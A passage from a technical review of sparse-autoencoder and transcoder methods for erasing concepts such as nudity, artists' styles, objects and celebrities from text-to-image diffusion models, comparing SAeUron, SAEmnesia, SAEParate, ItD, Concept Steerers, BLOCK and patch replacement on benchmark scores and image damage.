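In their tuned settings, Cywiński and Deja suppressed one feature for cats, two for dogs, five for frogs, and 30 each for trees and waterfalls, with multipliers from −5 to −30. Many of these features respond to parts of an object, so erasing the whole object means finding the features for all the parts that matter. For a style, by contrast, the single best feature identified it about as accurately as all 20,480 features together.

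Similar objects also share parts. During the first 10 of the 100 denoising steps, the ranking selects the same feature, number 17704, for both cats and dogs, because it responds to the heads of both animals. Suppressing it to remove dogs therefore damages cats, more than removing cats damages dogs. In later steps, the features selected for one animal are inactive or much weaker in images of the other. The early steps have probably determined only that there will be an animal's head, not which animal's.

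Where the intervention is applied may also matter. Objects stayed visible even with the object block switched off, so other blocks must carry enough information to draw them. An SAE on a single block cannot remove what the other blocks contribute.

### Assigning each concept its own feature

If the trouble is that objects are scattered over many features, one remedy is to train the SAE to gather each of them into one. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, start from an SAE trained without labels and use SAeUron's score to find the top feature for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles. They then continue training with labels taken from the prompts. The loss becomes

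L = L_SAE + β · (L_CA + η · L_DC) + λ · L_1

where L_SAE is the ordinary loss from the previous section. Each of the other terms has its own job:

- L_CA, the concept assignment loss, is −log σ(v), where v is the assigned feature's value before the TopK rule and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the prompt mentions a dog and the dog feature has v = 0, the loss is 0.69. At v = 3 it is only 0.05, so training pushes the feature up whenever its concept is present.
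- L_DC, the decorrelation loss, is the average correlation between object features and style features. It discourages the dog feature from rising and falling together with the Cartoon feature.
- L_1 penalises large values. This restrains the assigned features, because L_CA never penalises a feature for being active when its concept is absent.

The best settings were β = 3, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. With β = 10, the generator produced completely white images.

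After this training, the highest score of any feature for "Flowers" rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Tuning also takes far fewer trials, because SAEmnesia always suppresses one feature and only has to try 7 multipliers for each object. The unsupervised method has to try each multiplier with 30 possible numbers of features, which makes 210 combinations.

On UnlearnCanvas objects, Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia scores 94.65% on unlearning accuracy (UA), 91.39% on in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) and 88.48% on cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA). They put its 91.51% average 9.22 points above SAeUron's, but they compare it with their own run of SAeUron's published code, which averaged 82.29%. Cywiński and Deja's own object scores for SAeUron average 89.96%, which reduces the gain to 1.55 points. Compared with those scores, SAEmnesia removes the target far more often but preserves other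 concepts less well. Its UA is 15.8 points higher, its IRA 4.1 points lower and its CRA 7.1 points lower. For styles, the average was already 98.10% and rose to 98.19%.

Cassano and colleagues also tested the terms separately. With only object labels, the average on objects was 85.59%. Adding style labels raised it to 89.82%, and the decorrelation loss added another one to two points. They tried a stricter assignment loss, which makes the assigned feature compete with every other feature in the dictionary. It removed objects well, with a UA of 94.55%, but CRA fell to 57.71%, so it ruined many of the styles.

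The labelling may be one cause of the damage. Every patch of an image gets the labels of the whole prompt, so L_CA raises the dog feature's activation in patches of sky and grass too. Suppressing the feature could then alter the background, where much of the style is visible.

The extra terms also do not separate similar objects. L_DC compares objects with styles but never dogs with cats. In the reported version of SAEmnesia, dogs and cats still shared their most active feature in 10 denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. A version trained from scratch with the same terms reduced this to 3 steps, but its average was slightly lower.

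The single features do help when many objects must be removed. After nine objects were removed one after another, SAEmnesia had a UA of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. SAEmnesia also did better on everything that should have stayed, but its accuracy there was still only 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron. SAeUron's success with 49 styles therefore does not extend to objects, and SAEmnesia only partly fixes this.

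A single feature did not fully capture nudity. Suppressing the top feature left 47 detections on I2P, compared with 18 for SAeUron, which needs 205 features to reach that number. Suppressing two features with a multiplier of −600 left 9. Cassano and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of nudity to concentrate the concept in a single feature.

### Separating concepts without limiting them to one feature

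Confining a concept to one feature makes less sense when the target is a combination, such as dogs in the Cartoon style. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEParate, a method that lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features.

They first combine the patches of each image into one code. Patches count in proportion to the cross-attention they pay to the concept's words in the prompt, so for "dog" the animal contributes more than the sky. They scale this combined code to length 1 and call it u. A contrastive loss then compares the codes of different images. For an image i and another image j of the same concept, it is

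−log [ exp(u_i·u_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i·u_k / τ) ]

where k runs over all other images in the batch and τ is 0.07. The dot product u_i·u_j measures how similar the two patterns are. Suppose a dog image has a similarity of 0.9 to another dog and 0.8 to a cat, and the batch contains nothing else. The loss is then 0.21. If training lowers the similarity to the cat to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.003. Activations of the same concept from neighbouring denoising steps go into the batch together, so that each one has at least one partner.

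The second change adds a layer with a smooth nonlinear function (GeLU) to the encoder. An ordinary SAE encoder is a single linear map followed by a cut-off, which may be too rigid to separate overlapping concepts. The decoder is still linear, so suppression works the same way as in SAeUron.

Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately for objects, with one-eighth of the usual training prompts:

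| Version | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14% | 96.74% | 97.45% |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82% | 95.23% | 91.55% |
| Extra layer only | 47.55% | 96.69% | 97.53% |
| Both | 95.59% | 96.48% | 93.46% |

The extra layer helps only when combined with the contrastive loss. On its own, it makes the SAE more flexible but doesn't train it to separate concepts, and UA falls. With both changes, the average patterns of different concepts became almost unrelated. A measure of their similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.06, whereas with the contrastive loss alone it fell only to 0.71. The sets of features selected for different objects no longer overlapped.

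With all the training prompts, the object scores compare as follows:

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 95.20% | 95.91% | 94.26% | 95.12% |
| SalUn (fine-tuning) | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's figures | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |

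SAEParate gains about 5 points over SAeUron on objects, and almost all of the gain is in UA. On styles, its scores are 99.60%, 99.24% and 98.30%. Its average over all six scores is 97.09%, up from 94.03% for SAeUron and 94.85% for SAEmnesia. UA for objects may have little room left to improve. Cywiński and Deja observed that nothing takes the place of an erased object, so the classifier's labels become largely random. If the labels were spread evenly among 20 objects, 5% of the images would be labeled as the erased object, and perfect erasure would score 95%.

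The methods differ much more when they erase combinations of a style and an object. If the target is dogs in the Cartoon style, the model should still draw dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark measures this with scores for style consistency and object consistency. SAeUron scored 16.98% and 75.84%, so removing one combination usually spoiled related ones. Kim and colleagues adapted SAEmnesia by giving each pair its own feature, and this version scored 59.58% and 11.18%. SAEParate scored 93.49% and 91.66%, and it removed the target in 94.11% of cases.

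For this test, Kim and colleagues also changed the training. Only images that matched in both object and style counted as partners, and images that matched in just one were weighted four times as heavily among the images to be pushed away. They also filled at least a fifth of every batch with the combinations they were going to erase. The result shows that an SAE can keep such combinations apart if its training concentrates on them, but not that an SAE trained for general use would.

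The main drawback of both supervised methods, SAEmnesia and SAEParate, is that they need labels during training. SAeUron's dictionary can be trained before anyone knows which concepts it will be used to erase, although the training data must include relevant images. For a concept that comes up after training, Cassano and colleagues propose using SAeUron's procedure and suppressing the feature with the highest score. When they trained on half of the styles, this gave a UA of 53.07% on the other half, hardly better than the 50.69% they measured for SAeUron.

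### Retraining a block and bounding the edit

The methods described so far keep the SAE attached to the generator. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, use it only to produce training examples. They work on SDXL-Turbo with four existing public SAEs. For a given concept, they pick the block whose SAE contains the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature with at least 20% of that score. They multiply the top feature by a negative factor and the others by proportionally weaker ones, then decode the result to get the output the block should have produced without the concept. Finally, they fine-tune only that block to produce these outputs for prompts with the concept and its original outputs for other prompts.

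Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches failed to remove them. Across four concepts, the retrained model's forgetting success rate in single-step generation averaged 36.34 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Part of this margin comes from the weakness of the competing methods, since Xiahou and colleagues also found that methods designed for older Stable Diffusion models do much worse on SDXL-Turbo. Storing the block's inputs and outputs in advance cut the training time per iteration by 46.4%, because the rest of the generator did not have to run.

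As written, their formula leaves out the reconstruction error that SAeUron adds back. The block therefore learns to match an imperfect reconstruction when a prompt contains the concept, so those images could lose some detail.

Once the block is retrained, generation takes no longer than before. Attaching SAeUron to SDXL-Turbo made generation 73.3% slower in one set of measurements, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Cassano and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.56% and Kim and colleagues one of about 2%. SDXL-Turbo takes only 0.68 seconds per image, so any fixed time spent running the SAE adds a larger percentage.

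SAeUron's fixed multiplier causes another problem, because it can push a feature far below zero. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, remove only as much of a concept as they find. Their targets are people, and they want to erase Barack Obama without changing Joe Biden. They apply their SAE to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of the U-Net, but the rule itself would work in either place. It first measures how far a token's code z lies from the average code r of other prompts, in the direction d of the target:

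α = max((z − r)·d, 0)

It then subtracts s·α·d, where the strength s is between 0 and 1. In the Cubism example, if the Cubism feature has r = 0.02, full strength (s = 1) would lower its value from 5 to 0.02, whereas SAeUron lowered it to −2. A token already at or below the average along this direction stays unchanged.

Shivam and colleagues tested eight celebrities, each with four similar people whose faces should be preserved. At full strength, the erased person's face had a similarity of 0.160 to its original version, as measured by a face-recognition model, while the similar people's faces had 0.760. A combined score for erasing the right face and preserving the others was 0.636, compared with 0.543 for UCE and 0.300 for SAeUron. The face results are incomplete because the detector found no face in 20.8% of the images of erased people. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also draws some celebrities so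 inconsistently that a low similarity is weak evidence of erasure. On 10,000 ordinary captions, FID rose only from 15.71 to 16.11.

Applying the same bounded rule directly to the text encoder's activations, without an SAE, erased the targets slightly better, at a rate of 0.399 compared with 0.387. But similar people kept only 0.722 of their facial similarity, compared with 0.848 with the SAE. In this test, the SAE's features made the erasure more selective but not stronger.

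## Suppressing features in the text encoder and the layer after it

Shivam and colleagues put their sparse autoencoder in the text encoder, which processes the prompt once, before the U-Net starts. The U-Net runs at every denoising step, so editing in the encoder takes little compute by comparison. Very different generators also share this stage. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TEA* that text has to pass through the encoder in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 too. They also cite a study that traced image attributes to a few parts of the text encoder but to many parts of the U-Net.

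### Sparing the features that other concepts share

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD). Its SAE is trained on the residual stream of Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP text encoder, with each token's activation as one training sample. The dictionary has 524,288 features for 768-dimensional activations, and 64 features are active at once. Smaller dictionaries separated concepts less well. The training texts were 30,000 COCO captions and 27,000 short phrases containing the names of 200 celebrities and 200 artists. Training took 56 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 28 hours or more for SAeUron's dictionaries on a workstation GPU. Part of the time saved comes from not generating images to collect activations.

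A concept often spans several tokens. For "Bill Clinton", ItD encodes both tokens, gives each feature the higher of its two values, and keeps the features with the highest values. Some of these also matter for other people. ItD therefore makes the same kind of list for every concept in a retain set, and strikes out any feature that appears on one of those lists:

F_erase = F_target \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

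Suppose the top three features for "Bill Clinton" stand for "Bill", "Clinton" and "politician". If the retain set includes Bill Murray and Jimmy Carter, their top features would probably include "Bill" and "politician", which leaves only "Clinton" to suppress. A larger retain set protects more concepts but leaves fewer features to suppress, and retaining a concept very similar to the target could exclude the features that matter most. To erase several concepts, ItD merges their feature lists.

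During generation, ItD multiplies the remaining features by a strength λ and decodes the result. In example images, λ = −2 was enough to remove celebrities and artists' styles, while removing nudity required λ = −4.

Decoding also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. SAeUron adds this error back, but ItD uses the SAE as a classifier to decide whether to edit the prompt at all. If e is the original activation and ê is the decoded one after suppression, their difference is

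e − ê = r + (1 − λ) · Σ s_i f_i

where r is the ordinary reconstruction error, and s_i and f_i are the value and direction of each selected feature. For a prompt without the target, the sum is zero and only r remains. If one selected feature has a value of 5, its direction has length 1 and r is negligible, the squared difference is 25 at λ = 0 and 225 at λ = −2. A threshold can therefore separate the two kinds of prompt, and Tian and colleagues did find that the classifier improved as λ became more negative. (Their printed rule outputs 1 when the error is *below* the threshold, so 1 presumably means that the target is absent.) When the classifier finds no target, the original activation continues unchanged and the image comes out exactly as before.

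Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once, after which a celebrity detector recognised none of them. It still recognised 100 other celebrities in 89.12% of their images, the same share as before. But those 100 people were also in the retain set, so the result is weak evidence about people outside it. A harder test used 10,000 prompts from real Stable Diffusion users, which played no part in training the SAE. The FID between images generated before and after erasure was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for CPE, the next-best method. With the threshold low enough to catch every target prompt in the test, the classifier flagged fewer than 5% of these user prompts.

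Erasing 100 artists' styles gave a similar FID of 1.07 on the user prompts. In some examples, however, erasure turned an image with no people in it into a photograph of a person. The test prompts were phrases such as "Painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name, so without the name they give the generator little to draw.

For nudity, Tian and colleagues used the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" to select features. NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 743 to 18, matching SAeUron. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, compared with seven for the unmodified model, so the method failed on that category. FID on COCO captions barely changed, and the CLIP score fell from 31.02 to 30.42. The SAE accounts for 0.22% of generation time, regardless of how many concepts it suppresses.

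### Subtracting a concept from every prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, do without both the feature selection and the classifier. The user describes the concept in words, and the text encoder turns the description into an activation x_C. The method then adds a multiple of its decoded features to the activation x of any prompt:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

ENC is the SAE's encoder. A negative strength λ removes the concept, and a positive λ adds it. The prompt's own activation never goes through the SAE, so it has no reconstruction error.

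Suppose an SAE has one feature for nudity and one for people, and the description activates them at 4 and 2. With λ = −0.5, every prompt loses 2 along the nudity feature's direction and 1 along the people feature's direction. "A woman in a garden", which starts with strengths of 0 and 3, ends up with −2 and 2. ItD would not change this prompt. Concept Steerers slightly weakens the people feature, but the negative nudity value could help if the backbone tends to generate nudity when the prompt doesn't call for it.

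It is unclear how much the SAE contributes. If it reconstructed x_C perfectly, the formula would subtract half of the description's own activation, apart from a constant offset, which doesn't require an SAE. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried this direct subtraction and two variants, and show examples where these methods left nudity in the image or spoiled the picture. However, they also omit the TopK step when steering because it discarded useful information, so the edit can use far more than the 32 features that TopK keeps during training.

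On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of I2P images with detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.59% at λ = −0.1 and to 0.36% at λ = −0.5. These figures are probably optimistic, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the same I2P prompts and used the results to choose its layer and size. Layer 10 of 12 worked best, while steering at layer 4 left nudity in 3.85% of images.

FID on COCO rose from 16.71 to 18.67, but 22 volunteers who compared 50 pairs of harmless images preferred the steered image about as often as the original (44.7% and 44.9% of the time). Steering added 0.14 seconds to the 3.02 seconds it took to generate an image.

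Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the text encoder partly because many image generators use the same few encoders, so one SAE could serve several generators. But they trained new SAEs for SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, and tested both only with example images. On SDXL-Turbo, adding "winter" removed the leaves from a tree, and adding "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a full-body view. Stronger steering sometimes changed other things, such as the style of a bench.

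On FLUX.1-dev, nudity disappeared from a few I2P images at strengths around −0.3. The SAE for that model is applied only to T5, so the pooled CLIP vector stays unedited. These examples show that the method can work on FLUX.1, but not how often.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

ItD and Concept Steerers attach extra code to the text encoder. BLOCK, a method by Kumar and colleagues (ICML 2026), instead replaces the layer between the encoder and the backbone. They argue that this makes the erasure harder for someone with the model's files to remove.

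The newer generators all have a linear layer that converts the text encoder's output to the vector size the backbone uses. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 also take in text through a small feed-forward network (MLP) that processes the pooled text vector. Kumar and colleagues found that they had to replace both the linear layer and the MLP in these models to suppress concepts effectively. Infinity uses a pooled vector only to make its start token, and replacing its linear layer was enough.

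The replacement is a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace computations through the MLP layers of language models. While an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes a layer's input x and imitates that layer's output y:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Once ŷ is close enough to y, the transcoder can replace the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used an L1 penalty to keep the code sparse. Kumar and colleagues switched to TopK with k = 32 because the penalty left many features dead and didn't clearly separate active features from inactive ones.

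Besides the squared error between y and ŷ, BLOCK's loss includes the errors of two other reconstructions, one with 128 active features and one with only dead features. These extra terms have little effect on removal but help preserve the rest of the image. When Kumar and colleagues removed styles from Infinity-2B using a transcoder trained without these terms, UA was 88.60% and CRA was 59.87%. With both terms, UA was 86.80% and CRA was 90.30%.

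Training needs only the text encoder and the layer being replaced. Kumar and colleagues used 17,600 prompts for the linear layer, combining 20 objects with ten styles or no style. The transcoder for the pooled vector needed 330,000 prompts because each prompt gives only one sample.

### Redirecting a concept to the empty token

To remove "Van Gogh", BLOCK runs the concept's tokens through the transcoder and records which features are active. It does the same for the empty token, which represents the absence of text. TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, so BLOCK can pair each feature i of a concept token with a feature p of the empty token.

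The aim is for the concept token to produce the empty token's output. Let z_i be the recorded value of a concept feature, e_p the value of its partner for the empty token, w_p the partner's decoder column, and w_i′ the new column for feature i. The outputs are equal if

Σ z_i w_i′ = Σ e_p w_p

One way to achieve this is to make the two sides match pair by pair. Setting z_i w_i′ = e_p w_p gives

w_i′ = (e_p / z_i) · w_p

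The offset b_dec is the same for both tokens, so it doesn't affect the result. BLOCK also adds a tiny constant to z_i to avoid dividing by zero.

For example, suppose a transcoder has two features and k = 1. The token "Cubism" activates feature 1 with a value of 4, and that feature's column is (0.6, 0.8). The empty token activates feature 2 with a value of 2, and its column is (0, 1). Without the offset, the tokens' outputs are (2.4, 3.2) and (0, 2). The rule changes the first column to (2/4) · (0, 1) = (0, 0.5). "Cubism" now produces 4 · (0, 0.5) = (0, 2), the same as the empty token.

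The match is exact only for the recorded value. A text encoder's vector for a token depends on the surrounding words, so in another prompt "Cubism" might activate the feature at 6 and produce (0, 3). The output is then 1.5 times as strong as intended, but it still contains nothing from the old column. The rewrite also affects other words that activate the same feature, which a filter for the word "Cubism" would miss.

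BLOCK can also change the output for unrelated prompts, because it redirects every active feature of the concept's tokens and has no retain set to spare the shared ones. If one of the features for "Cubism" represents paintings in general, prompts for other paintings lose it too. If the concept shares a feature with the empty token, the rewrite generally changes the empty token's output as well. The choice of partners matters little in practice. When Kumar and colleagues paired features at random, no score changed by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

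### What BLOCK removes

The UnlearnCanvas style classifier recognised the intended style in only 2% to 6% of images from these newer generators, so Kumar and colleagues had a vision-language model, LLaVA, choose one of ten styles or 20 objects for each image. Two people also judged 100 images. Both saw the intended style in 89 of them, and LLaVA gave the intended label to 84 of those 89.

The second column of the table shows how often LLaVA recognised the styles or objects before any removal. LLaVA recognises the requested style in only 31.8% of images from the unmodified FLUX.1-dev, so that model would already have a UA of 68.2% for styles.

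| Model and target | Recognised before | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 62.1% | 69.6% | 67.3% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 94.3% | 68.0% | 93.0% | 67.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, styles | 31.8% | 88.6% | 36.1% | 96.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, objects | 95.3% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 38.2% |
| Infinity-2B, styles | 38.8% | 86.8% | 39.6% | 90.3% |
| Infinity-2B, objects | 95.6% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 38.3% |
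| Infinity-8B, styles | 63.2% | 85.4% | 63.7% | 95.5% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 96.4% | 90.2% | 95.7% | 61.4% |

The low retention scores on FLUX.1-dev and Infinity-2B mostly reflect how poorly the unmodified models draw styles. IRA for styles is slightly higher than the unmodified model's accuracy on all four generators, by as much as five points on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Removing one style should not make a model better at the others, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The clearest damage is on Infinity-2B, where removing an object lowers recognition of other objects from 95.6% to 84.5%.

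BLOCK is least effective on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where LLaVA still detects the removed style in 30.4% of images and the removed object in 32.0%. The closed-form method UCE removes objects better on that model, with a UA of 84.45%, but its IRA is only 82.23%. On FLUX.1-dev, UCE's UA for styles is 67.43%, slightly below what the unmodified model would score, so UCE does not appear to have removed the styles.

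BLOCK also reduced I2P nudity detections on FLUX.1-dev from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE, and lowered the success rates of several adversarial attacks. FID rose from 21.32 to 22.78.

BLOCK removes concepts one after another more successfully than closed-form edits do. After it removed ten objects, its average of removal and retention scores was still above 70% on all four generators. LOCOEDIT, a closed-form method, lost more than 30 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B.

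The transcoder is less effective at erasing concepts missing from its training data. Kumar and colleagues trained one for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five of the ten styles. UA was 71.18% for those five and 52.63% for the others. The unmodified model would score about 38% over all ten styles, so the method weakens unseen styles, but LLaVA still recognises them in nearly half of the images. IRA was also lower for the unseen styles, at 51.03% compared with 69.57%.

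Each new backbone needs its own transcoders, which take about 101 minutes to train for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 90 for FLUX.1-dev, and 11 to 13 for the Infinity models. Once they are trained, removing a concept takes 0.3 to 1.02 seconds. UCE needs only about five seconds of preparation and adds no time to generation, while BLOCK adds 0.43 to 0.60 seconds per image on the diffusion models and about 0.2 on Infinity. BLOCK uses less extra memory than UCE, for example 1.9 gigabytes compared with 10 on FLUX.1-dev.

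### Content that gets past a text edit

Farashah and colleagues give a mathematical argument for working on the text, which also makes its limits clear. Their own method, TEA, fine-tunes the encoder until a second network can no longer tell prompts for the concept from harmless ones. For any edited encoder,

R_concept ≤ R_harmless + D

R_concept is the share of images that show the concept when the prompt asks for it, and R_harmless is the share when it doesn't. D is the largest difference, for any classifier, in how often it flags encoded text from the two groups of prompts. R_concept can exceed R_harmless by at most D, because the prompt affects the backbone only through the encoded text. For example, if R_harmless is 1% and D is 4 percentage points, R_concept is at most 5%.

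However, making the two groups indistinguishable does not reduce R_harmless. Farashah and colleagues take it to be close to zero, but innocent prompts can produce unwanted images. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) therefore tests explicit prompts such as "naked figure" separately from I2P's mostly innocuous ones. Suppose a painter's works in the training data are mostly nudes. The painter's name might not activate any nudity feature, in which case ItD and BLOCK would let the prompt through and the backbone would generate the nudity.

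ItD's 18 remaining detections on I2P suggest that CLIP's features reveal many such prompts. BLOCK's 153 detections on FLUX.1-dev suggest that others are missed, although the two figures come from different generators. Concept Steerers subtracts the concept from every prompt, so it may still help when the prompt gives no hint of the concept.

The argument also assumes that the user supplies only text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) points out that most erasure tests cover only text prompts, even though people also use learned embeddings and latents made from images. For example, to vary an existing picture, a program can add noise to its latent and let the backbone denoise it. If the picture contains nudity, that content goes straight to the backbone, and none of the three methods can filter it out, even with an empty prompt. A learned embedding, which is a vector trained to represent a particular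 thing, does enter with the text, but it need not resemble any word, so it may activate features that nobody selected for suppression.

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that ItD and Concept Steerers break the link between the words and the concept but leave the backbone's visual representation of the concept intact. The same applies to BLOCK, because the blocks that draw the image keep their original weights.

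## Why suppressing features damages images

An SAE in the U-Net can identify the patches that contain a horse quite precisely, but suppressing the same features often ruins the picture. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) shows this with images of horses generated at increasingly negative multipliers. The horse remains at weak settings and disappears at strong ones, along with much of the picture. Cassano and Renzulli had also developed SAEmnesia, so they are partly criticising their own method.

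### Too weak or too strong

Suppose the next layer detects a cat by adding the values of three features: head, fur and legs. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and their values in ordinary images lie between 0 and 10. One patch has the values 3, 4 and 3, totalling 10. SAeUron suppresses only the head feature. If that feature's average in cat images is 0.4, SAeUron multiplies its value by 0.4γ.

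| Multiplier γ | Head | Fur | Legs | Total for "cat" | Length of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| −1 | −1.2 | 4 | 3 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| −5 | −6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7.8 |
| −30 | −36 | 4 | 3 | −29 | 36.3 |

At −1, fur and legs still add up to 7, so the cat stays visible. At −5, the total is close to zero, but only because a large negative head value cancels the fur and legs. The patch's values are then (−6, 4, 3), whereas a patch of grass would have values near (0, 0, 0), and the next layer never received a head value of −6 during training. At −30, the activation is six times its original length, and training did not determine how the layer should handle such an input. If the layer rescales its input to a standard length, as many layers do, everything else in the patch, including the style, shrinks to about a sixth of its original size.

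No single multiplier works for every patch, because the rule pushes a feature further below zero where it was originally stronger. With a multiplier of −5, a patch with the values 6, 4 and 3 ends up with a total of −5, while a patch on the cat's side with the values 1, 6 and 3 still has a total of 7. The UnlearnCanvas styles mostly avoid this problem because one feature captures each style and a multiplier of −1 is enough.

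### How much damage suppression does

Cassano and colleagues measured the damage for four SAEs. Three run on Stable Diffusion 1.5: SAeUron's, SAEmnesia's and G-SAE, a design from language models that ties features to labelled concepts. Surkov and colleagues trained the fourth on SDXL Turbo. For each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, Cassano's team generated an image with and without suppression and compared the activations at the SAE's layer. The first two columns below show how many activation values and vector lengths fell outside the original distribution at the median multiplier.

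| SAE | Values outside | Lengths outside | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Most original activations had a length of around 100, while some reached 1,000 after suppression. But the shift does not exactly predict the damage. G-SAE produces the fewest artifacts, even though almost all its activation lengths fall outside the original distribution.

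The last column comes from Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model that labelled each image good or bad. Its instructions define a bad image as one that has a large patch that breaks with the surrounding style, is mostly a single flat colour, or shows a faint silhouette on a flat background. Without suppression, it found artifacts in 2% of 1,020 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 1% of 1,020 SDXL Turbo images.

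The rate also varies widely between objects. With SAeUron, it was 98.0% for birds, 88.2% for cats and 31.4% for humans. The multiplier alone does not explain this, because Cywiński and Deja list a multiplier of −5 for both birds and humans, and −30 for cats, in an earlier version of their paper.

To check the automated judge, 18 people rated 150 images. By majority vote, they found artifacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images, but the judge had flagged only 39.5%. They found none in the images made without suppression, but the judge had flagged 10%. The raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge therefore flags some undamaged images but misses more than half of the damaged SAEmnesia images, so the 49.8% in the table is probably too low.

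Xiahou and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their tests of SAeUron. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it removed the target in 97.4% of images, but FID for unrelated content was 267, compared with 65 to 87 for the four other methods. On SDXL, FID was lower, at 47, but SAeUron removed the target in only 42.1% of images. Xiahou and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and different settings might have given a better balance.

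### Replacing patches

The remedy that Cassano and colleagues propose, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the SAE only to find the object. At each denoising step:

1. The SAE encodes every patch. PER marks a patch if any of the features selected for the object is above its average value at that step.
2. PER widens the marked area by one patch, so a single marked patch becomes a block of up to 3 × 3.
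3. For each marked patch, PER picks an unmarked patch of the same image at random and copies its activation over the marked one. If every patch is marked, it uses random noise instead.
4. The U-Net continues with the new activations.

In the cat example, replacement only requires the head feature to fire. Copying in a patch of grass replaces the whole activation, so the fur and legs disappear too, even though nobody selected features for them. Replacement also has no multiplier to tune, whereas the suppression methods try six to nine values per concept.

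Widening the mask matters because patches next to the marked ones often contain part of the object. With SAeUron's features, UA was 49.12% without widening, 85.37% when the mask was widened by one patch, and 88.82% when it was widened by two. With SAEmnesia's features, however, the second patch lowered IRA from 91.92% to 85.16%.

The model produced each copied activation itself, but the activation now sits in a different place, for example grass in the middle of a cat's back. Cassano and colleagues found that the values of the copied patches were distributed much like those of all patches, but this does not test whether the new arrangement is normal. In one comparison, copying from the nearest unmarked patch, which would seem more natural, lowered UA from 77.84% to 59.51%, perhaps because nearby patches still carry traces of the object.

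The next table gives the object scores before and after switching from suppression to PER.

| SAE | UA | IRA | CRA | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% → 85.37% | 85.57% → 81.14% | 74.14% → 86.55% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% → 91.37% | 91.39% → 91.92% | 88.48% → 97.97% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.14% → 94.02% | 96.14% → 96.11% | 95.56% → 95.87% | 43.1% → 22.5% |
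| SDXL Turbo | 13.92% → 14.41% | 85.55% → 86.06% | not measured | 61.0% → 8.0% |

Artifacts became much rarer with all four SAEs. This is better evidence that unusual activations cause the damage than the comparison between methods, because only the edit changes and the SAE stays the same. Images of other objects also improved, with FID falling from 50.56 to 34.88 for SAeUron's features and from 40.82 to 33.35 for SAEmnesia's, but UA also fell slightly for both.

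In a second study, 26 participants compared images from SAEmnesia with and without PER on 47 pairs, giving 1,183 judgments. They preferred PER in 74.8% of judgments and suppression in 3.6%. They called both images bad in 19.5% and both good in 2.1%. Cassano and colleagues emphasise that PER won 95.5% of the judgments that were not ties, but this figure leaves out the many judgments that both images were bad.

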